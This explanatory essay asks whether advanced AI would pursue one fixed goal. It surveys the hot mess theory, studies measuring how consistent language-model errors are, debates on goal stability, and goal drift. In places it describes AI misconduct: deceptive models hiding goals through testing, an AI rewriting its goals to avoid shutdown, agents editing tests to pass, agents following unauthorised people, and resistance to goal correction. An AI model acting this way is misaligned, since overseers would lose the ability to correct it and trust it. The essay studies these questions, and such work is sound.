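A paperclip maximizer would fail in the same way every time, by sacrificing what people want to make more paperclips. If a model resists shutdown in one conversation and cooperates in an otherwise identical one, it is harder to tell what it is aiming for. Researchers can therefore look for aims by giving a model the same task repeatedly and checking whether it fails in similar ways.

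### The hot mess theory

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the paperclip story assumes a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this, because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and they keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. He proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

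To test it, he asked four people to list 60 animals, humans, organizations and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He described coherence as how well a single fixed utility function explains what the entity does, how well its behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. The entities ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent, and this held for living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike.

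The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so only because we understand fewer of its actions. His three descriptions of coherence can conflict. For example, a large company has many loosely related aims, so no simple goal explains everything it does, but it might pursue each aim without undermining its own efforts.

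A commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that the essay is reassuring only if less coherent agents can't harm more coherent ones. People are probably less coherent than ants in the survey's sense, but they can still harm ants. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this problem, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total grows tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent still becomes five times as effective. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub concluded that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

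### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms of two components of statistical error. Bias is the distance between a model's average behavior and the right behavior. Variance measures how widely its individual attempts scatter around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the footnote into an experiment, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the team. They used the standard formula

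Error = Bias² + Variance

and defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The ratio is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose two models each attempt a programming task many times, and ten tests check each attempt. Model X always passes the same eight tests and fails the other two. Model Y passes each test 80% of the time and fails different ones on different attempts.

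| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error (share of tests failed) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared bias | 0.2 × (1 − 0)² = 0.2 | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The two models fail equally often, but only X fails the same tests every time. With pass-or-fail tests, the ratio is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed. That chance is zero for X and 80% for Y.

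For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula that measures distance between probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The squared version gave similar trends.

### Longer attempts and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models. All write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions; MMLU, a general knowledge test; SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software bugs; and safety questions, such as whether the model wants to survive or would accept changes to its objectives. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The model stayed the same across attempts, and only the randomness in its output, and sometimes the sample questions in its prompt, changed. Statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining the model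 instead.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with length in all the main comparisons. They sorted questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, and coding tasks by how many actions it took. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, which a model that firmly aimed to stay connected presumably wouldn't do. But the results were noisier for safety questions, which are the closest to the paperclip argument, and the team left out the sets with no noticeable trend when it charted the multiple-choice ones.

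Harder questions usually take longer, so the rise in error-incoherence might reflect difficulty. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though the two halves were about equally accurate, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the rise. But longer reasoning might make more of the wrong options look plausible, whichever model writes it.

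When the team raised the amount of reasoning that models were allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself may not cause the incoherence. Perhaps some attempts run long because the model is already unsure. In newer models, long reasoning can also accompany correct answers. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that on the hardest third of a set of logic puzzles, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote 73,400 tokens (pieces of words) when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong.

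Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

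Averaging several attempts lowered the ratio of variance to total error, as statistical theory predicts. The team collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32. Averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and doesn't change the bias. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.04 and the ratio from 80% to 50%. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect, and developers have good reason to build agents that check their own work.

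### A network trained to pursue a goal

The researchers also deliberately built a simplified mesa-optimizer. They started with a program that takes small steps downhill to find the bottom of a function shaped like a stretched bowl. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate the program's steps, then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points.

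In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, a model capable enough to be dangerous would probably aim at roughly what its training rewarded, and its failures would mostly be accidents.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the smaller networks had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming at the wrong place. A child can likewise always get 7 × 8 wrong without wanting a different answer. The bias in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often training produces a capable system with the wrong goal. The variance is also unusual. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the differences came from where they started rather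 than from chance.

### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM's main complaint was that error-incoherence isn't what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever goes wrong, but nearly all of its error comes from variance, so it gets almost the highest possible score. In the programming example, a model that passes every test 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99%, while one that does so 20% of the time scores 20%. A superintelligence that made rare, random slips would look extremely incoherent by this measure, and the slips would reveal little about what it was doing the rest of the time.

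One of the researchers replied that they wanted to know what a model's failures look like, not how common they are. Companies work hard to reduce total error but don't try to change how much of it is variance. If a model's failures are scattered, an unintended goal that appears in one run is unlikely to appear in the next. This matters for a plot that needs many copies of a model to cooperate, or one copy to keep the same secret goal for years.

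Consistency across runs matters less if a single run can do enough damage. Suppose a model picks a different unwanted goal at the start of each run and pursues it skillfully until the run ends. Its failures would be inconsistent across runs, but each run would contain something like a small paperclip maximizer. Commenting on RobertM's post, a member of the team acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are consistent, and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for their measure. The team originally called it "incoherence" and changed this to "error-incoherence" in a revised version.

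A commenter who defended the paper thought that a model like this would be unstable, because whatever made it choose a new goal each time could make it choose again halfway through. That is plausible if the model loses track of what it was doing, but less so if it writes down its plan and keeps returning to it. (Drift during long tasks is a subject of its own.)

The measure also can't detect a goal that a model is hiding. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI behaves well while it is being tested, so its hidden goal would add nothing to its measured bias. The researcher who replied to RobertM said that a deceptive AI fits their framework because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This is true once the AI acts on its goal, but the measure would only reflect that if the AI did so during testing.

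Failures with different causes can also look the same. An agent that deletes a customer's files might have lost track of a warning it read hours earlier, never looked for one, or read it and decided the files didn't matter. Only the last suggests a problem with what the agent values. Researchers could start to distinguish these causes by repeating the warning just before the agent decides. If it then leaves the files alone, it had probably lost track of the earlier warning.

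Varying one's behavior can also be the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so even a perfect player's moves would vary. A model can also have consistent preferences, like those Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models, and still make scattered mistakes about how to satisfy them.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception to their conclusion. They divide bias into two parts:

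Bias = (average behavior − what training rewards) + (what training rewards − what developers intended)

They believe the second part of the bias was negligible in their experiments, since a correct answer to a science question is both what training rewards and what people want. They worry that this part would come to dominate the error when training rewards the wrong thing. Greater capability should shrink the variance and the first part of the bias, but it does not correct a badly chosen reward. For instance, a coding agent that has learned to edit its tests will do so more reliably as it becomes more capable, so its failures will become more consistent.

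Bostrom's factory AI fails in this way, because it does exactly what its designers specified. The study therefore gives little reason to dismiss his version, but it is more relevant to Yudkowsky's, in which the network ends up with a goal that nobody chose. The commenter who defended the paper argued that a system with powerful general abilities and a wrong goal ought to fail consistently, because it would be able to achieve that goal. If so, scattered failures are some evidence that models aren't becoming such systems. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes mostly from exam questions, bug fixes and very small networks.

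In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also argue on theoretical grounds that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave over time amount to optimizing a fixed goal, so developers would have to work hard to get this behavior. RobertM replies in a post that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet training achieves that, and that companies are already making the effort.

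### Repeated runs of newer models

The models in the study were among the best available in summer 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No one seems to have published the same measurement for the stronger models, but several groups have given newer models the same task more than once.

These models still vary a lot between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores changed between runs on 18% of 50 tasks for an OpenAI Sol model and 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. The Sonnet figure was 25% in a second set of runs covering 87 tasks, so this measure of consistency also varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which could leave their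 aim unchanged.

Other work shows that many mistakes are consistent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs across 11 model families. An agent tended to take the same wrong path each time on tasks it always failed. Its path varied more on tasks it sometimes passed, where it often failed by gradually straying from an approach that worked.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers would match. On a set of math problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that he could restrict to problems both modes got wrong.

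This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, because the measures differ. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Hägele and colleagues would record a lot of variance, while Althoubi would find that the wrong answers always match. He also compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than long reasoning with short. His results are a reason not to treat consistent errors as evidence of a goal, since a model can keep making the same algebra mistake without aiming to.

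*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested more realistic failures in 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.1. The study gave agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as changing a password, and then added four hazards. For example, someone other than the user might ask for a different password, or an app might return an error without showing whether the password had changed. With all four hazards, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

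Retrying didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts on 56% of the tasks with hazards, and those failures look more like bias than random accidents. For the stronger models, the most damaging hazard was a request from someone who had no authority to change the task. In those cases the agent followed the wrong person's instructions, which it could do consistently without having a goal of its own. But the strongest models were less consistent from one attempt to the next when hazards were present.

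## Whether competing drives settle into one fixed goal

Today's models may have scattered drives, but those drives could merge as the models become more capable. In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, a mix of learned habits eventually turns into one fixed goal. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect that.

### Why expect a wrapper at all

He was writing about the fixed-goal wrapper, the control loop of the traditional paperclip machine. He noticed that writers on AI risk tend to assume that the AI has a single final goal, that the loop decides which abilities to use and when, and that nothing inside the AI can change the goal, including anything it learns while playing chess or proving theorems.

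The wrapper, the part of an AI that directs all its planning toward one fixed goal, doesn't make the AI good at anything. If a paperclip maximizer plays chess well, that is because it can find winning moves, and its goal of making paperclips doesn't help it find them. The same ability could work in a system with no wrapper. Humans became far more capable than other apes and can plan across very different areas of life, though no fixed goal directs all that planning. Our goals change, and we often welcome the change. Engineers deliberately built a kind of wrapper around AlphaGo's network, but nostalgebraist points out that such programs play well even without it.

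He also separated fixed preferences from consistent ones. Earlier writers had argued at length about whether an advanced AI's preferences would be consistent, but assumed they would stay the same. An AI could have one consistent ranking of all outcomes on Monday and a different consistent ranking on Friday. A trader could profit by selling it paperclips on Monday and buying them back for less on Friday, but by its Friday preferences the AI would only be getting rid of paperclips it didn't want.

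An AI that already had a wrapper would protect its goal, but nostalgebraist replied that this doesn't explain how the wrapper got there.

### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that goals could start out unstable and become stable later. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other half, and the werewolf has similar reasons to get rid of human Alice. They could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Both would prefer a stable goal, even though they disagree about which one, because otherwise each would keep undoing what the other does.

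Suppose an AI runs a laboratory's computers. A drive to finish experiments controls it during the day, and a drive to save electricity controls it at night. We can score each drive's success out of 10.

| Arrangement | Experiments | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments always come first | 10 | 0 |
| Saving electricity always comes first | 0 | 10 |
| The drives alternate | 4 | 4 |
| The AI runs only the most valuable experiments | 7 | 7 |

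Alternating would give 5 and 5 if switching lost nothing. But shutting down an experiment halfway loses results, and restarting it wastes power, so each score drops by 1. The compromise does better because a few experiments produce most of the results, while the others use most of the electricity. The AI's planner, or further training, only has to compare the two options to reach the compromise, without any bargaining between drives.

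Either drive would score higher with full control (10) than with the compromise (7). But if an attempt to seize control succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the drive with a score of 0, its average score is 10*q*. The attempt is then better than the compromise only if *q* is above 70%.

### Why a compromise can look like a single goal

Suppose the laboratory AI has two more schedules available, one scoring 9 for experiments and 4 for electricity and the other scoring 4 and 9. Call the two scores *x* and *y*. A compromise is efficient if no available schedule raises one score without lowering the other. We can show that an efficient compromise maximizes a weighted sum of the scores:

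1. Plot every available pair (*x*, *y*) on a graph. If the AI can toss a coin to choose between two schedules, it can also achieve, on average, any point on the line between them. The available points therefore form a region with no dents, which mathematicians call a convex set.
2. Because the compromise is efficient, all the points that would be better on both scores lie outside this region.
3. Those better points also form a region with no dents, so a straight line through the compromise separates the two regions. The line has the equation *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* = *c*, for some weight *w* between 0 and 1.
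4. Every available point lies on the line or below it. The compromise therefore has the highest available value of *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*.

With equal weights, the schedule that gives 7 and 7 scores 7, and the one that gives 9 and 4 scores 6.5. An AI that follows the compromise acts as if it were maximizing a single utility function, even if it still contains two drives. This can fail without the coin toss. If the only options were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), then (4, 4) would be efficient, but no weights would select it, because one of the others always scores at least 5.

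The weights might also depend on the situation. Suppose the AI gives experiments a weight of 0.7 when a deadline is near, which is half of all days, and 0.3 otherwise. It picks the schedule with scores of 9 and 4 when a deadline is near and the one with 4 and 9 on other days, so it averages 6.5 on both scores. Constant equal weights would have given it 7 on both. The AI therefore has a reason to use the same weights in every situation, if its drives are sensitive to results over the whole year.

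That condition may well not hold. A drive that responds only to whether code works loses nothing when the model pursues unrelated goals outside coding. There is also no loss if results before a deadline are more valuable, as in Grace's example of red balls on Tuesdays. So the argument applies best to drives that can plan across situations, and much less to simple habits.

The proof shows that weights exist, but it doesn't show that they will stay the same. If further training strengthens the drive to save electricity, the AI may move to a new compromise that is just as efficient as the old one. Its preferences would be consistent before and after, but its goal would have changed. The AI will have a fixed goal only if something also stops the weights from changing later.

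One reader of the exchange suggested that a drive might include a preference for giving way under certain conditions. A surgeon, for example, may want to stop thinking like a surgeon when she gets home, in which case her drives at work and at home wouldn't push to override each other. Another reader objected that Bensinger's argument would also imply that humans automatically pursue their goals strategically, which we don't. This reader expected any pull towards a single arbitrary goal to be tiny compared with the pull of training data and the goals people deliberately give their systems.

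### The risks of building a maximizer

Even if Alice and the werewolf would gain from a compromise, they might be wise not to hand control to a new agent that maximizes that compromise. nostalgebraist argued that a powerful, unchecked optimizer will overfit its target, finding extreme choices that score very well on its exact utility function and terribly on almost any other.

The laboratory AI might build a successor to maximize the equal-weighted score but forget to include staff comfort. A weak successor might never think of switching off the air conditioning, but a strong one would do it, because this saves electricity without affecting the experiments. The original AI may have had a minor drive that stopped it from doing such things, but that drive would restrain the successor only if the original AI remembered to include it in the score.

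Fixing a goal also fixes the ideas used to define it. nostalgebraist describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, at thirty. The adult's interests grew out of the child's as she learned more about the world. A mind whose goal was fixed at eight would eventually understand how confused its idea of a spaceship was, but would keep pursuing a goal based on it.

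So an AI with competing drives that wants a more coherent successor has its own alignment problem. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies a mathematical model of an agent that can change itself. If the agent's only limitation is incomplete knowledge of its environment, changing itself doesn't lead to misalignment later. But if it optimizes imperfectly, its alignment with the original goal can decay exponentially. For instance, if each change preserved 95% of the alignment, only about 36% would remain after 20 changes. An AI that understood this might change itself very cautiously.

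Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects an advanced AI to overcome most such obstacles. Commenting on Neyer's *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), he said he might not fully trust copies of himself, but would trust them much more than the rest of the world. His answer is more convincing about copies than about redesigned successors, because a copy starts with the same drives and a successor has them only if the redesign preserved them.

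Vladimir Nesov argued that an AI could build a maximizer without being one. He agreed with nostalgebraist that human values aren't structured like a wrapper, and thought the same might be true of the first advanced AIs. But he argued that if a maximizer is the most efficient way to use the universe's resources, an AI that declines to build one wastes an enormous amount of whatever it values. He called the possibility that nobody ever builds one "not impossible, merely impossibly sad". So an AI with several drives that conflict with human interests could still leave the future to a maximizer that also conflicts with those interests.

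Nesov's argument is strongest for an AI that keeps valuing additional resources. If a modest amount would nearly satisfy all its drives, the AI has little to gain from using the rest of the universe efficiently, and it might reasonably decide that the risk of overfitting is worse than the waste.

### How new values grow out of old ones

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, offered a more peaceful account of how values change. He argued that a system can have reason, given its existing values, to adopt a new one when the existing ones give no guidance in an unfamiliar situation. For example, someone who values being nice, not stealing and not killing may find that those values don't settle which charity to choose. Utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare, would give them a way to choose. But it also applies to stealing and killing,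 so adopting it could leave the old values with no influence.

Pope expects a kind of negotiation. The person looks for cases where utilitarianism conflicts strongly with what they already value, and on finding one, they can modify the new value, limit it to choosing charities or reject it. He thinks any learning system that acquires values is likely to go through something like this process, which we know as moral philosophy. He also accepts that sufficiently rational drives should reach an efficient compromise that makes the system act as if it had a utility function, but he expects the system to distort its old values as little as possible in reaching that compromise.

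Ngo is less confident that the old values will survive. In *Value systematization*, he describes a process in which an agent comes to see its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they began to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to weigh simplicity against conservatism, by which Ngo means preserving its existing values and goals. Utilitarians, for example, accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant in return for a very simple principle.

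Training could push an AI in the same direction, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that cover many cases. An AI that values obedience and human morality might systematize them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values curiosity, better tools and stocks of resources might end up valuing power over the world. Ngo uses this possibility to criticize the hope that an AI made of many shards will be safe. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it helps. Some of an AI's drives could similarly end up with almost no influence on the compromise.

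He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. If an AI values resources in general but its later training involves only money, it might end up with a simpler interest in money. This could make an AI safer. Suppose it behaves well only to get a chance to pursue a hidden goal later. If the hidden goal rarely affects what it does, training might replace both the goal and the plan to pursue it with a direct motive to behave well.

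Ngo doubts that systematization would go as far as Yudkowsky's microscopic paperclips. He argues that an AI's earlier values would count against such an alien goal. He adds that a goal about molecules isn't necessarily the simplest, since an AI that understands the world at many scales would also have simple ways to represent power, intelligence or human flourishing. He admits that the whole account is very speculative.

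A commenter asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would switch to valuing a fourth, simpler thing that explains them. The agent could use the simpler value as a shortcut and return to the original three whenever the shortcut failed. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that highly capable minds will probably find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. But the correction needn't make the values simpler. Another commenter compared moral judgment to chess, where experts learn increasingly detailed rules with many exceptions. An AI could settle a conflict between honesty and kindness by learning which matters more in each kind of case.

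Anthropic's experiments give mixed evidence. After training on ethical advice, a model behaved as if it had learned a broad value, but other attempts to shape Claude's character often had only narrow effects.

### Gandhi's pill

Bostrom and Omohundro expect an AI to keep whatever goal it ends up with, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. The usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, a stronger version of Pope and Turner's murder pill. Gandhi refuses it because he currently doesn't want people to be killed, and he knows that taking it would make him more likely to kill them.

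Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it needs two conditions. The agent has to foresee how changing itself would affect its later actions, and judge the future by its current utility function. Suppose a machine makes six paperclips a day for five days. After the first day, it could replace its goal with one that gives 10 points a day for doing nothing.

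- Judged by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 5 × 6 = 30 and replacing it is worth 6.
- Judged by whatever goal it has on each day, keeping the goal is still worth 30, but replacing it is worth 6 + 4 × 10 = 46.

The machine keeps its goal if it uses the first method and gives it up if it uses the second. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and types a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1, so it no longer needs to win games.

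*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows the first method in a simulated agent that makes cars. The agent could change its reward function without making fewer cars at that step, but it avoided every change that would have made it act differently later. If natural processes in its world could corrupt the function, the agent also had an incentive to block them.

In ordinary training, gradient descent changes a network's parameters whether or not the network's present goals favor the change. A network could resist only indirectly, as a deceptive mesa-optimizer would, by behaving the way training rewards so that its goals aren't changed.

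The pill argument is also compatible with an AI changing its *beliefs* about what its goal requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI that aims to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. Suppose such an AI is 95% sure that fetching coffee is worth 1 to its owner, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it has badly misunderstood and fetching it is worth −1,000. The expected value is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so it should ask first. It would welcome correction because that helps it achieve its goal. But the goal of doing what people want would still be fixed, so a mistake in how designers defined it could be just as hard to correct as a mistake in any other fixed goal.

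### Giving up part of a goal

A maximizer can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are considering turning it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to treat them well, because the AI would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So the AI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

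Suppose an AI that only wants to maximize paperclips has a 10% chance of staying on if it keeps that goal, and would make 1,000 paperclips if it stayed on. With a new goal, it would have a 90% chance of staying on but would make only 500. Keeping the old goal yields 100 paperclips on average and changing it yields 450, so the AI should give up its goal of maximizing paperclips.

An AI might change its goal so that others treat it better, but if it could get the same treatment by pretending to have changed, it would rather keep its old goal. Miller and colleagues therefore expect such changes mainly when others can at least partly observe the AI's utility function and the AI cares how they treat it. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it, like the one in the paperclip story, would not have this reason to change.

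Their paper also shows how a series of sensible changes can defeat the original goal. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to give half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that values thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer chose both changes, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

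The AI could have protected itself by having the first compromise forbid later changes that its original goal would oppose, but its ally might then have trusted it less. The same problem could arise between competing drives within a single AI if the AI can renegotiate their compromise whenever its circumstances change.

### Whether it is irrational to abandon a goal

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the pill argument more directly in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish between being rational in choosing means to one's goals and being rational in having those goals. Bostrom's argument relies only on the first kind of rationality, since he allows that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Southan and his colleagues argue that an agent is never irrational in this first sense for abandoning its goal.

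A critic of the paper explained Southan and his colleagues' reasoning with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. She works towards her goal on the first day, and by the time she stops on the second, it is no longer her goal. According to Southan and his colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

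The critic replied that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows her decision will prevent it. Other readers thought the paper described an extremely shortsighted agent, or one that violates Everitt and colleagues' second condition because it doesn't judge the future by its current goal.

Southan answered that an agent needn't be shortsighted to abandon a goal. It can look ahead, see that it will no longer have the goal, and conclude that failing to achieve it won't matter by then. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. This is compatible with Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to keep them, since that finding describes a tendency, not a requirement.

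The critics seem right about Marian, because on the first day she wants a blue wall, not just to avoid failing at whatever goal she happens to have. But the dispute shows that whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it judges its future, and its skill at finding ways to achieve goals doesn't determine how it makes that judgment.

Whether a trained network's competing drives settle into one fixed goal depends largely on what developers reward. Suppose they reward a coding agent only if a week-long project works at the end. Agents that stop working toward that goal on the third day get no reward, so training favors agents that keep pursuing it until the project is finished. Training doesn't similarly favor keeping the same goal during the next project, because an agent still improving last week's program would score worse.

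## Whether drifting goals make catastrophe less or more likely

If an AI's goals keep changing, some steps of the paperclip argument get weaker, but so do some reasons for trusting an AI that has behaved well so far. A paperclip maximizer that stopped pursuing paperclips after a month would seem less dangerous than one that never stopped, but it would still own the factories it had built, and its next goal might be worse.

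Goal drift, meaning change over time in what a system pursues, has at least four sources:

1. Further training changes a model's parameters, sometimes after people have finished testing it.
2. Context within a task can change what a model does without changing its parameters, as the text it is working from gets longer.
3. Other agents' messages and finished work can lead a model to take up their aims or habits.
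4. In self-modification, an AI changes its own parameters, stored notes or tools.

A change that comes from context usually ends with the conversation, while a change in the parameters affects every copy of the model from then on.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks its team's answers might hold up the whole job by accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that there is no agreed test for telling drift from sensible adjustment. A military planning agent should change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but not because it has misread what its commander wants.

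### How drift could prevent a catastrophe

Taking over the world is presumably a long project, and an AI that keeps changing its goals may never finish it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is especially vulnerable to drift because it depends on one hidden goal lasting through years of testing. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) write in *Inherited Goal Drift* that the risk from deceptive agents is currently lower because agents can't pursue goals steadily over long contexts.

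One test of this steadiness has agents run a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was. An AI that can't reliably run a vending-machine business would struggle to carry out a secret plan for years. However, capable models did succeed in most runs, and a plot might need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe.

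An agent that expects its goals to change might turn down power that its later self could misuse. But it might instead try to keep its goals from changing.

An AI's goals can also change for the better. If an AI protects its first goal, its developers have to get that goal right the first time. In an experiment by Menon and colleagues, an agent managed an investment fund for 15 rounds with instructions to maximize profits. The researchers then told it to minimize carbon emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

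However, a goal that can change won't necessarily improve. Someone has to notice what is wrong with it and correct it, and later drift could undo the correction.

### How drift could cause one

When people test an AI, they learn about the goals it has at the time. If those goals keep changing, they can infer less from a good result about what its goals will be next year, and each change is another chance of getting a dangerous goal.

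The other worry is that drift may leave the dangerous part of an AI's behavior unchanged. TekhneMakre, replying to nostalgebraist's question about wrappers, argued that a mind that keeps shifting what it pursues "will still pursue most convergent instrumental goals". Suppose an AI gathers computers to prove theorems, then switches to designing bridges, and later to predicting the weather. It may never finish any of these projects, but each new goal gives it a reason to keep the computers it has and get more.

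The word "most" matters here because a mind whose goals keep shifting is evidently not preserving them. The argument also requires the AI to plan ahead for each goal. An AI with a series of small goals, each achieved in an afternoon, would not accumulate computers. An AI that had accumulated computers might give them back if one of its goals came with restraint like Thorstad's about robbing banks.

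### A simple model

These arguments can all be right at once, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a plan takes 20 stages, with a 5% chance at each stage that the AI's goal changes, and 90% of new goals require the same resources as the first one. Separately, suppose an AI goes through 20 goals, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
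| The original goal lasts through all 20 stages | 0.95^20 | 0.36 |
| The AI wants the same resources throughout | (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^20 | 0.90 |
| At least one of 20 goals is dangerous | 1 − 0.98^20 | 0.33 |

Drift interrupts nearly two-thirds of the plans, but it interrupts the gathering of resources only a tenth of the time. An AI that wanted only paperclips and knew these odds might still gather less. Suppose it could make 100 paperclips now, or spend the same effort on a factory that will make 250 after the last stage. With a fixed goal, it would build the factory. If its goal can drift, the factory has only a 36% chance of making paperclips rather than something else. The factory is then worth 0.36 × 250 = 90 paperclips on average, so the AI does better to make the 100 now.

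The first and last rows describe different amounts of drift. With a 5% chance of change at each of 20 stages, an AI has two goals on average, including the original, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 4%. To go through 20 goals, its goal has to change at almost every stage, and then a dangerous goal lasts only one stage.

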